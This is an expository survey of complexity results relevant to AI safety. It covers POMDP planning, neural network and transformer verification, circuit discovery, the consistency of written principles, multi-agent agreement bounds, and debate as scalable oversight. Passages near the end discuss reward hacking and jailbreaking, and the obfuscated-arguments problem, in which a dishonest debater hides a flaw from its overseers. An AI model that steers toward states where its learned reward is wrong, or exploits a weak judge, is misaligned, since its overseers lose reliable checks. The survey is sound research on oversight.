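Approximate planning is less demanding when observations reveal enough about the state. Dobson and colleagues call a POMDP ρ-decodable if some method of guessing the state from a single observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. The sensor on the storeroom door has ρ = 0.8. For any fixed ρ, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best in quasipolynomial time, meaning the exponent in the running time grows only logarithmically. A linear program can find the largest ρ in polynomial time, whereas the best constant for an earlier condition, ℓ₁-observability, is NP-hard to compute.

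The algorithm relies on at least one of the last L guesses almost certainly being right. Given the latest correct guess, it could compute the belief from the actions and observations since then. Because it is unknown which guess that is, the algorithm tracks a probability for each of the L possibilities.

Golowich and colleagues proved that planning in ℓ₁-observable POMDPs requires quasipolynomial time if the exponential-time hypothesis holds. The same conditional lower bound applies to decodable POMDPs.

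Hidden preferences can make ρ very small, because ρ is at most the number of possible observations divided by the number of states. If a person can react in ten ways and has a thousand possible preferences, ρ is at most 0.01. To reduce the chance that every guess is wrong to one in a million, L must be 9 when ρ is 0.8, but 1,375 when ρ is 0.01. The bound on the running time is exponential in L.

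## Verifying policies that are neural networks

If the verification problem lists every state of the environment, a neural network policy is no harder to check than any other. An inspector can run the network once on each state, write the chosen actions into a table and evaluate the table. But a policy that acts on camera images or continuous sensor readings has too many possible inputs to try one by one, so the inspector has to reason about the network itself.

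Researchers usually ask whether any input in a given region makes the network produce an output in a forbidden set. Linear inequalities describe both the region and the forbidden set. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The region can contain all situations in which another aircraft is close and on a collision course, and the forbidden output is the advice "clear of conflict".

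Each unit in these networks computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is active if z is positive. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0.

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Any input that causes a violation is a short proof that the network is unsafe, since an inspector can quickly check it by running the network. Certifying that no violation exists is the same question with "yes" and "no" swapped, so it is coNP-complete. Unless NP equals coNP, some safe networks therefore have no short proof that they are safe.

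### Building a network from a 3-SAT formula

To prove hardness, one can turn any 3-SAT formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Small groups of units compute the formula's logical operations.

- "Not x" becomes 1 − x.
- "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" becomes y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃). If all three inputs are 0, then y = 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU term is 0 and y = 1.
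- A formula with m clauses is true when the m values of y add up to m.

The inputs can also be fractions, which would break the reduction. With every input at 1/2, the three entries of each clause add up to 3/2, so every clause passes. The network therefore also computes t(x) = x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable. On [0, 1], t(x) equals x up to 1/2 and 1 − x after that, so it is zero only at 0 and 1.

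Let A be the sum of the y values and B the sum of the t values. The region contains all inputs between 0 and 1, and an output is forbidden if A ≥ m and B ≤ 0. Some input produces a forbidden output exactly when the formula has a solution.

The hardness does not depend on exact arithmetic. Even if the forbidden set allowed B to be as high as 0.1, every input would still have to be within 0.1 of 0 or 1. If a clause were false after rounding, its entries would add up to at most 0.3, so it would still fail.

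This construction needs only one hidden layer. A formula with 100 variables and 500 clauses needs 700 hidden units. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test networks that Edoardo Manino built on the same principle, half from formulas with a solution and half from those without. Because the right answers are known in advance, these networks can expose bugs in verification tools.

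### Splitting into cases

Fixing which units are active makes the network a linear function, so a linear program can find a violation or rule one out. If the region is so small that no unit can switch between active and inactive, one linear program is enough. Otherwise, the simplest method is to try every combination of active and inactive units. With 30 undecided units, there are 2^30 = 1,073,741,824 combinations, which would take about 12 days at a thousandth of a second each. With 300, there are about 2 × 10^90.

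Many combinations are impossible, especially if the network has few inputs. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches along a straight line, and 300 lines divide the plane into at most 45,151 pieces. For one hidden layer and any fixed number of inputs, the number of pieces is polynomial in the number of units, so the problem is in P. The reduction from 3-SAT does not apply in this case because it needs a separate input for every variable.

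Reluplex, an algorithm by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method for linear programs by letting some units temporarily break the rule that their output is max(0, z). It then repairs these units one at a time and splits a unit into two cases only when necessary. Earlier specialised tools could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units, while Reluplex proved properties of ACAS Xu networks with 300 units. Its worst-case running time is still exponential, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out.

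Two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites a network to have more undecided units without changing its outputs. The competition uses it to make old test problems harder.

### Bounds on the output

Most of the leading tools compute bounds that are certain to contain every possible output, a method known as bound propagation. Suppose a robot's distance from the middle of a corridor is x, between −1 and 1, and a network sets its steering effort to

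y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The effort must never exceed 1.5. It equals the absolute value of x, which is at most 1, but the tool has to prove this from the units.

The crudest method passes intervals through the network. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too wide to prove the requirement, because it ignores that the two units cannot both output 1 for the same x.

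A better method, CROWN, bounds each unit's output with straight lines. If a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example, the two units' outputs are at most (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the x terms, which gives y ≤ 1 and proves the requirement. For a lower bound, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and a refinement called α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the tightest final bound.

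Bound propagation is sound, meaning that it never approves an unsafe network, but it is incomplete, since its bounds may be too wide to prove that a safe network is safe. Because it can return "unknown" in such cases, it can run in polynomial time despite the hardness result.

A tool can then split the problem and compute new bounds for each part. In the corridor, even the interval method succeeds if it treats positive and negative x separately, because one of the units is always 0 in each case. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRAT, a tool that combines the two techniques and is complete for ReLU networks if it has enough time, though the time needed can be exponential.

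### Transformers

Language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens, such as words or parts of words. For each position in the text, an attention layer scores the other positions and takes a weighted average of their information, with more weight on higher scores. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified version, unique hard attention, in which each position takes information only from the position with the highest score. Ties are broken in favor of the leftmost or the rightmost position, depending on the layer.

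Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a transformer accepts at least one text, of any length, is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two transformers accept the same texts. Neither problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. If "accept" stands for a forbidden output, the first problem is again a search for a violation.

The proof uses a tiling puzzle on a floor with 2ⁿ columns and any number of rows, where neighbouring tiles must match. A text describes the floor row by row and gives each tile's column number in n binary digits. One attention layer compares each tile with the tile just before it. Another finds the tile in the previous row by giving the highest score to earlier tiles with the same column number and breaking ties to the right. A transformer of size polynomial in n can therefore check an exponentially wide floor. Each row can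 represent a memory with 2ⁿ cells at one step of a computation, and the next row can represent it one step later, so a floor can record any computation that uses exponential memory.

The shortest text that the transformer accepts can be extremely long. A counter with 2ⁿ binary digits runs through 2^(2ⁿ) values, or about 1.8 × 10^19 when n = 6. For the matching upper bound, Bergsträßer and colleagues translate the transformer into an LTL formula that is at most exponentially larger. Deciding whether any text satisfies an LTL formula takes memory polynomial in the formula's length.

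Several restrictions change the result, and one that might be expected to help does not.

- **Ties.** If every layer looks only at earlier positions and breaks ties to the left, the problem is in NEXP. In the tiling puzzle, such ties would always lead back to the first row.
- **Precision.** Storing every number with a fixed number of bits does not make the problem easier. The proof works even with fixed-precision whole numbers.
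- **Length.** If texts can have at most L tokens, and L is polynomial in the transformer's size, the problem is NP-complete. A violation is then short enough to check by running the transformer, and a text can list truth values for the 3-SAT construction. If L can be exponentially large, the problem is NEXP-complete, because a text can describe a square floor with 2ⁿ rows and columns.

Real context windows are finite, so the NP-complete version is closer to practice than the EXPSPACE-complete one. Exhaustive search is still infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 texts that are ten tokens long.

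The simplification omits the averaging that real attention performs. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) defends it as a stepping stone, partly because real transformers often concentrate their attention on very few positions. But the hardness result does not automatically carry over to ordinary attention. Unique hard attention can recognise everything that ordinary attention with fixed precision can, but an ordinary transformer might need to be much larger to do the same checks. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave this open. They also cite Sälzer and colleagues' result that verification is undecidable for ordinary attention without position encodings if the precision is finite but has no fixed limit.

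### A network that acts repeatedly

A policy's actions affect its later inputs, so checking one action at a time can miss a problem. Steering a robot slightly to the left may be acceptable at any one moment, but doing it fifty times in a row may drive the robot into a wall.

If ReLU units can also represent the environment's response, an inspector can join T copies of the policy and the environment into one network. Deciding whether any starting state leads to a collision within T steps is still NP-complete if T is polynomial in the size of the input, but the network grows in proportion to T. A policy with 300 units contributes 6,000 units over 20 steps, not counting those for the environment.

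Without a limit on the number of steps, the difficulty depends on how much the state can store. If the state consists of n bits, the problem is PSPACE-complete, because ReLU units can imitate the logic gates of a computer with n bits of memory. If the state includes numbers of unlimited precision, the problem is undecidable, because a single number can then store unlimited information, like a belief in a POMDP, and ReLU units can use two such numbers as the tape of a Turing machine.

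An inspector can sometimes avoid following whole runs by finding a set of states with three properties: it contains every starting state, it contains no forbidden state, and every step from a state in the set ends in the set. The robot can then never reach a forbidden state. Checking the set involves only one step, so it is an ordinary network-verification problem. One competition benchmark, cersyve, uses this method on nine control tasks with two to six state variables. It defines the set with a second network, which is merged with the policy and the environment into a single network. If a proposed set fails the check, the policy may still be safe, since another set might work.

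VNN-COMP mostly tests networks outside a control loop. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki et al., 2026) describes a separate competition for networks that control a changing system.

### Finding circuits inside a network

An inspector may want to know which part of a network produces a certain behaviour, rather than only check the network's outputs. Interpretability researchers call such a part a circuit. On one simple definition, a circuit is a set of hidden units that gives the same answers as the whole network when all other hidden units are set to 0. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies problems of this general kind. Under the simple definition, the difficulty depends on which inputs the circuit must cover.

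If a circuit has to match the network only on a given list of inputs, checking a proposed circuit is easy, but finding the smallest one is NP-hard, by a reduction from set cover. In the earlier set-cover example, a robot needed k jobs that together satisfied every possible preference. Here, each listed input stands for a preference and each hidden unit for a job. The unit outputs 1 on an input if the job satisfies that preference and 0 if not, and the network answers "yes" if the outputs add up to at least 1. A circuit of k units therefore still answers "yes" on every listed input exactly when the k jobs together satisfy all the preferences.

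If the circuit has to match the network throughout a region, even checking a proposed circuit is coNP-complete. Hardness can be shown by adding a final unit, ReLU(A − B − m + 1), to the network built from a 3-SAT formula. This unit outputs 1 when A and B form a forbidden output and less than 1 otherwise, and the network answers "yes" only when the unit outputs 1. A circuit with no hidden units always answers "no", so it matches the network everywhere exactly when the formula has no solution. Some researchers still aim for circuits with provable guarantees, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

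### What current tools can verify

VNN-COMP gives an idea of what is feasible in practice, despite the hardness of the worst case. In 2026, thirteen tools took part, and the main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. These are some of the networks:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is safe in a given range of situations |
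| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | The label stays the same under small changes to the image |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label stays the same under small changes to one or more pixels |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94 per cent. It combines linear bounds with splitting. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

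Ladner and colleagues also report results for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for violations by following the network's gradients and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 violations, against 1,182 for the winner, but proved only 544 properties, against 1,982. Part of the gap in proofs arises because the designers of some benchmarks had removed properties that basic bounds can prove. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

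The tool developers vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, and many of the networks are unusually easy to analyse, so a success rate of 94 per cent does not mean that ordinary networks of these sizes are easy to verify. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with a simpler one. Other networks were specially trained to be verifiable, which can lower their accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen tested α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained this way, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. The tool ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 properties overall, and on 14 per cent of the properties for one network. Two of the six classifiers, trained to withstand larger changes to the image, labelled only about 57 per cent of unaltered test images correctly.

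The tools can be wrong. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid violation, although the winner did so only once. Rounding is another source of error, because many proofs treat a network's arithmetic as exact. In 2025, the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another.

Frontier language models are far larger than any network in the competition. GPT-3, released in 2020, already had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16 and about two million times as many as the vision transformers. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT* (2026) as a step towards verifying large GPT models.

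Another obstacle, besides scale, is that someone has to describe the inputs and the forbidden outputs mathematically. In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, one set of sentences comes from people asking a chatbot whether it is a robot. The designers reword each sentence in several ways, use a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, and draw a box around the resulting points. The tools then try to prove that a classifier with about 4,000 parameters labels every point in the box as such a question. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers or any rewording that falls outside the box.

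## Written principles and the values of many people

Most people would state their requirements for a chatbot in words rather than as numerical ranges. AI companies also use words, in documents called constitutions or model specs, and train language models to follow them. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2026) studies how hard it is to decide whether such a document has a consistent reading.

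### Principles with ambiguous terms

Young models a set of principles as a list of ambiguous terms, each with two possible readings, and a list of constraints on which readings can go together. The problem is to decide whether some choice of readings satisfies every constraint. Young calls this problem semantic self-verification, after a self-referential statement that such a choice exists.

The paper's example has three terms.

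| Term | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Provide what users request | Serve users' best interests |
| Honest | Don't state falsehoods | Actively correct misconceptions |
| Privacy | Don't share data externally | Don't record conversations |

Two constraints limit which principles an assistant can combine. An assistant that provides what users request needs the conversation history, so it cannot also follow "don't record conversations". An assistant that corrects misconceptions has to serve users' best interests, because corrections may go against their explicit requests.

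Three terms with two readings each have 2³ = 8 combinations of readings. If "helpful" means providing what users request, the constraints force the first reading of the other two terms, which leaves one combination. If "helpful" means serving users' best interests, the other two terms can have either reading, which leaves four. Five of the eight combinations are therefore consistent.

Young proves the problem NP-complete by a reduction from 3-SAT. Each variable becomes a term whose two readings stand for true and false, and each clause becomes a constraint on three terms. The problem is in NP because one pass through the constraints can check a proposed choice of readings. The problem is thus satisfiability restated in terms of principles, and the known easy cases of satisfiability carry over.

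One easy case is 2-SAT, in which each constraint links only two terms, as in the example. A polynomial-time algorithm picks a reading for one term and follows the consequences. If they lead to a contradiction, it tries the other reading, and if that fails too, no consistent combination exists.

Another easy case is a list of Horn clauses, rules such as "if these readings hold, so does that one". An algorithm starts with the readings that are already fixed and applies the rules until nothing changes. Young recommends writing principles that overlap little and resemble Horn clauses. The two constraints in the example already have this form, since "correct misconceptions" and "don't record conversations" each imply "serve users' best interests".

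Young contrasts Horn clauses with a prompt from Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model critiques and rewrites responses according to written principles. The prompt asks for ways in which a response is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", and Young compares it to a clause with seven entries. But a response passes only if it is none of these things, so verifying it takes seven separate checks and no search through combinations.

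### What a fast answer proves

NP-completeness describes how the worst case grows as the list of terms gets longer, so it does not support Young's argument that an AI system that responds quickly to a question involving complex principles cannot have checked them completely. A real document has a fixed length. Thirty ambiguous terms have about a billion combinations, and a program that tries a hundred million per second needs 11 seconds to try them all. With 300 terms, trying every combination is impossible, but satisfiability solvers skip most combinations and routinely handle practical problems with thousands of variables.

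The principles also stay the same between answers, so a developer can check them once and store the result. A fast answer would be remarkable only from a program that was always right on lists of every length, because such a fast program would prove that P equals NP.

Young anticipates the objection that typical cases are easy, and replies that attackers search for the worst ones. Young describes jailbreaking (writing prompts that get a model to break its rules) as a real-world search for computationally hard cases. An attacker can add ambiguous terms in a prompt but does not write the constitution, and the paper gives no evidence that successful jailbreaks contain hard satisfiability problems.

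### Consistent readings and intended ones

Even a complete check would not show that a system interprets its principles as intended. Suppose a user asks for an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. The constraints are consistent with two readings of "helpful". An assistant that provides what users request would write the story, while one that serves users' best interests might add a moral or decline.

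Young therefore proposes the stricter problem of deciding whether a consistent combination exists and whether all consistent combinations agree on certain safety-critical terms. In the example, they disagree on all three terms. Young conjectures that this problem is complete for DP, the class of problems that combine an NP question with a coNP question.

A short reduction proves the conjecture. The standard DP-complete problem is to decide, for two formulas, whether the first has a solution and the second has none. The reduction turns all their variables into terms and adds one safety-critical term t. It keeps the clauses of the first formula as constraints and adds "or t" to every clause of the second. If the second formula has no solution, t must be true; otherwise, t can be true or false. So t has exactly one possible reading if and only if the first formula has a solution and the second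 has none. In practice, a solver can settle each term in two runs, one for each reading.

Young also applies the theorem to training, arguing that the critique-and-rewrite step in Constitutional AI is an instance of an NP-complete problem, so the training data it produces can only approximate compliance. The conclusion is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it, because nobody gives the model a list of readings and constraints, and a model can write an acceptable response without determining whether the whole document is consistent.

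Deciding what the principles mean is the greater difficulty. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between two values, including the shoplifting story. They gave three language models the full text of OpenAI's model spec and asked them to judge whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with it. Any two judges agreed only about 70 per cent of the time, and Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different interpretations of the principles.

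In a random sample of scenarios, all five models failed the check 1.1 per cent of the time. Where their responses differed strongly, all five failed 5.1 per cent of the time, and some of these cases exposed direct contradictions in the spec. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. A faster search through combinations of readings would not resolve a disagreement about what a word means.

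*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict or leave gaps, the people and algorithms that rank a model's outputs have to use discretion. People may decide differently, so the resources a specification requires also include the communication they need to reach agreement.

### Agreement among people and AI systems

Nayebi (2026) puts bounds on this communication in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*. There are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives, such as honesty and privacy. Each objective has a set of up to D possible states of the world and a function that scores each state between 0 and 1. Each agent has its own prior (the probabilities it starts with) and private information that rules out some states. All agents know what kind of information the others have. For each objective, the agents proceed as follows.

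1. One agent announces the score it currently expects.
2. The others rule out every state in which that agent would have announced a different number.
3. They update their own expected scores, and another agent speaks.
4. They stop when, with probability above 1 − δ, every two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε.

Suppose a route's danger score is 1 if the floor is wet and people are nearby, and 0 otherwise. A manager knows that the floor is wet, and a robot sees that nobody is nearby. Both initially considered all four combinations equally likely. The manager announces an expected score of 0.5, so the robot learns that the floor is wet. The robot then announces 0, so the manager learns that the route is safe. They agree after two messages.

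The table shows Nayebi's bounds for five objectives and ten agents, with ε = δ = 0.1 and ν = 0.5. Here ν is the distance between two agents' priors, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each state. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the numbers indicate only rough size.

| Bound | Formula | D = 1,000 | D = 2^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, any protocol | MN² log(1/ε) bits | 1,661 | 1,661 |
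| Lower bound, restricted protocols | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits | 252,000 | 262 million |
| Upper bound | MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages | 12.5 trillion | 12.5 trillion |

The second bound applies to protocols in which each bit changes the relative likelihood of two states by at most a constant factor and the agents establish a common prior before they agree. It also assumes that exactly one chain of overlapping private information links any two states.

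The upper bound comes from a two-stage protocol. In the first stage, surprising messages let agents rule out states until their beliefs fit a single common prior, which takes on the order of N²D messages per objective. In the second, all agents adopt that prior and use an earlier protocol by Scott Aaronson, in which the number of messages does not depend on D. Nayebi describes the upper bound as matching the second lower bound except for an added polynomial term. In the example, that term is by far the larger part, and it remains larger than the term that grows with D until D reaches 25 billion, roughly the number of states that 35 yes-or-no variables can describe.

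### How much the bounds establish

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, but the general lower bound grows only in proportion to the number of objectives. For one person and one AI system with a million unrelated objectives and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 27 million bits, or 3.3 megabytes. The required communication becomes impractical only if the number of objectives is exponentially large, for instance if every state has its own objective. The bound is also worst-case, so objectives that share structure may need much less communication.

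The factor N² is also doubtful. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, derives it from a problem in which each agent holds a private number and all must agree on a scaled sum. The proof shows that any two agents need about log(1/ε) bits, then adds this up over all pairs. However, the same message can serve many pairs. If every agent sends a rounded number to one coordinator, who sends back the total, about 2N log(N/ε) bits are enough. For 1,000 agents and ε = 0.1, that is about 27,000 bits, compared with 3.3 million for N² log(1/ε). A different construction might still justify N².

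The proof of the upper bound has a gap that matters more for values. It assumes that as long as agents disagree, someone will soon receive a surprising message, but this can fail when their priors differ. Suppose two people have the same information, but one expects a score of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Each would announce their own number in every state, so neither announcement rules anything out, and they can repeat these numbers forever without agreeing. The theorem needs a further assumption to exclude such cases.

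The dependence on D also comes from the assumptions. Nayebi notes that Aaronson's result shows two agents who share a prior need only about 1/(ε²δ) messages, regardless of the number of states. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) obtain the same figure without a shared prior, for a doctor and a computer model that discuss one case per day. For ε = δ = 0.1, the doctor and the model agree within 1,000 rounds on at least 90 per cent of days.

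Collina and colleagues assume that both sides are calibrated, instead of assuming a shared prior. For example, among cases where the doctor says 30 per cent and the model then predicts 20 per cent, 20 per cent of patients should turn out to have the disease. While more than a fraction δ of conversations continue, each further round reduces the average squared error by about ε²δ. The number of rounds is limited because the error starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0.

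Calibration requires outcomes that both sides eventually observe. A hospital usually learns whether a patient had the disease, but no later event reveals how much weight privacy should have had. The result therefore helps more with disagreements about facts than with those about values.

In a June 2026 talk with the same title as the paper, Nayebi recommends keeping the number of objectives small. A coding agent, for example, needs only a few, and a general system could start from widely shared ones, such as preserving human control.

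### Rare states and reward hacking

Real agents cannot compute with complete tables of probabilities, so Nayebi also considers agents that learn about one another's priors only by drawing samples. For two such agents who share a prior and accept ε = δ = 0.5, the paper's bound on the number of calls to the sampling and scoring routines has about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper bound for one protocol, so it does not show that agreement must take this long.

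The corresponding lower bound relies on a rare state. Suppose two priors are almost identical, but one gives a dangerous state a probability of ν and the other gives it 0. Telling them apart takes on the order of 1/ν samples. Nayebi sets ν to about e^(−D), which makes the number of samples exponential in the number of states, D. With 20 states, e^20 is about 485 million.

The exponential growth comes from this choice of ν, not from the number of states. A state with a one-in-a-million probability takes about a million samples to find, however many states there are. A state with probability e^(−D) can change the average of a score that ranges from 0 to 1 by at most e^(−D), so two agents could ignore it and still agree on the average to within any practical ε. The lower bound matters when the objective gives special weight to rare events, which Nayebi says the framework allows.

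Nayebi argues from this bound that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. Finite samples miss most rare states, including some with high losses, so the learned reward may be wrong there. For example, if a million states are equally likely, 100,000 samples leave about 90 per cent of them unseen. A system that optimises the learned reward may then steer towards states where that reward differs from the true one.

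The first part of this argument is sound, but the theorem doesn't prove the rest. It concerns samples from two priors and includes no policy that optimises anything. Unseen states lead to reward hacking only if the learned reward is too high in some of them and the system can reach those states. The argument also assumes that each state must be learned separately. If a rule such as "never reveal a password" generalises correctly, a few examples can cover millions of unsampled states.

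Nayebi advises directing oversight at safety-critical cases instead of trying to cover all states evenly. For example, suppose a failure occurs once in a million ordinary runs, but only in situations that make up one run in 10,000. Random testing needs about three million runs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Testers who can create those situations directly will see the failure in one run out of 100, so they need only about 300 runs for the same chance. But they have to know in advance which situations are dangerous, and a failure that occurs elsewhere remains as hard to find as before.

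## Checking answers with proofs and debate

A certificate is extra information that makes an answer quick to check. An input that triggers a forbidden output is a certificate that a neural network is unsafe, so a tester who finds one can show it to others, who can quickly confirm the failure. A tester who finds no such input has nothing comparable to show, and some safe networks probably have no short certificate of safety. A weak checker therefore needs other ways to oversee a strong system.

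### Finding a flaw, checking a design and designing a safe system

Suppose a judge can quickly decide whether a given design fails in a given scenario, and all designs and scenarios have short descriptions. An overseer's questions then fall into Σ₂P, which contains questions of the form "is there an x such that every y passes a quick check?", or Π₂P, which contains their negations.

| Question | Class |
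|---|---|
| Is this scenario a failure of this design? | P |
| Does any design pass this quick performance test? | NP |
| Does this design have a failure? | NP |
| Is this design free of failures? | coNP |
| Is any design free of failures? | Σ₂P |
| Does every design have a failure? | Π₂P |

Under this mapping, building a capable system without regard to safety is an NP problem, and designing a safe one is a Σ₂P problem, which is probably harder. The mapping depends heavily on its first row. A judge may not recognise a failure when shown one, for example if a plan does harm only years later. A failure can also be too long to show, such as a run with exponentially many steps. Deciding whether such a failure exists can be PSPACE-complete, as it is for a network that repeatedly updates n bits of memory.

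The complexity classes also describe worst cases, which a designer can avoid. If a specification only forbids hitting people, a robot that never moves satisfies it, so finding a design without failures is trivial unless the specification also requires the robot to be useful. A designer can also search for a design together with a short proof that it is safe. This is an NP problem because a checker can quickly verify the pair, but the search misses safe designs that have no short proof. Designing a system can therefore be easier than checking one that somebody else built without verification in mind.

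Cryptographers often lack such proofs. Anyone can confirm a working attack on a cipher, but confidence that no attack exists rests largely on years of failed attempts to find one.

### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof can establish some claims that have no known short certificate. In such a proof, a polynomial-time verifier asks a powerful but untrusted prover random questions. Suppose a device has two switches, x and y, each set to 0 or 1, and violates its specification when at least one is set to 1. The expression g(x, y) = x + y − xy is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Three of the four settings are violations, but a dishonest prover claims that there are none. The verifier does its arithmetic modulo 101 and checks the claim as follows.

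1. It asks for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) as a straight line in x. The true answer is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To support a total of 0, the prover has to send a different line, such as the constant 0.
2. The verifier picks a random x from 0 to 100, say 37. Two different lines agree at no more than one point, so the prover now almost certainly has to defend another false claim. Here it is that g(37, 0) + g(37, 1) equals 0, when the true value is 38.
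3. The verifier asks for g(37, y) as a line in y. The true answer, 37 − 36y, gives a total of 38, so the prover has to send a false line again.
4. The verifier picks a random y, calculates g(37, y) itself and compares the result with the prover's line. The lie survives with probability at most 2/101.

With n switches this takes n rounds, and replacing 101 with a large enough prime makes the chance of a successful lie negligible. A polynomial-time verifier can therefore become almost certain that a formula has no solution. Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE.

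The verifier in the example had to evaluate g at x = 37, which is not a possible switch setting. It could do so because it had the expression for g. If a person's judgement decides what counts as a violation, there is no such expression, and nobody can ask the person about a switch set to 37. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgement as a black box. Shamir's theorem is false for computations that consult a black box, as the paper points out, so it uses two competing provers instead.

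### Two debaters and a tree of claims

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (*AI safety via debate*, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for their answers in front of a human judge. The debaters take turns making short statements, and the judge decides who wins. One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are actually six. Alice has to split each disputed range in half and give counts for both halves that add up to her previous claim. The other debater, Bob, then chooses a half to dispute.

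| Range | Actual number of primes | Alice's claim | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 6 | 7 | Dispute |
| 0 to 7 | 4 | 4 | |
| 8 to 15 | 2 | 3 | Dispute |
| 8 to 11 | 1 | 1 | |
| 12 to 15 | 1 | 2 | Dispute |
| 12 to 13 | 1 | 1 | |
| 14 to 15 | 0 | 1 | Dispute |
| 14 | 0 | 0 | |
| 15 | 0 | 1 | Dispute |

If a total is wrong, the count for at least one of its halves is wrong too, so Bob can challenge a wrong count in every round until a single number is left. The judge only has to add small numbers and check whether 15 is prime. The full tree contains 31 claims, of which the judge sees nine. For all numbers below 2^300, the tree contains more than 2^300 claims, but the debate takes only 300 rounds. If Alice's original count is correct, she can split it truthfully every time, and Bob never has a false claim to challenge.

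The same method works for the control panel with 20 switches and reliable buttons, where the shortest solution may take about a million presses. Alice claims that the panel can reach the target within 2^20 presses and names its setting at the halfway point. Bob picks the half that he considers impossible, and they repeat this on the chosen half. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single press, which the judge can check. Since the panel problem is PSPACE-complete, the method covers all of PSPACE. Irving and colleagues prove the general theorem that every PSPACE problem has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play by both sides gives the right answer. Debates of polynomial length cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can search the tree of possible debates one branch at a time.

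The judge can decide a debate after reading only a small part of it. Suppose the judge's calculation can be written as a circuit with 2^20 logic gates, or about a million. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one he says is wrong, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use this method to prove that reading on the order of log n bits is enough for every problem in PSPACE, where n is the length of the input. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. These bounds count only the bits the judge reads, and they assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

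### When the honest debater cannot find the flaw

Real debaters have limited computing power, but to dispute the right range of numbers, Bob had to know how many primes each range contained. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from Beth Barnes in which the honest debater cannot find the false claim. Let x be the product of two large secret primes. Alice claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. A fast test tells Bob that x is not prime, so one of Alice's claims about the ranges must be false. But finding out which one means factoring x, and no efficient method of doing that on ordinary computers is known. If Bob guesses between two halves in each of 1,000 rounds, his chance of reaching the error is 1 in 2^1000. This is called the obfuscated arguments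 problem, and it has come up in experiments with debate.

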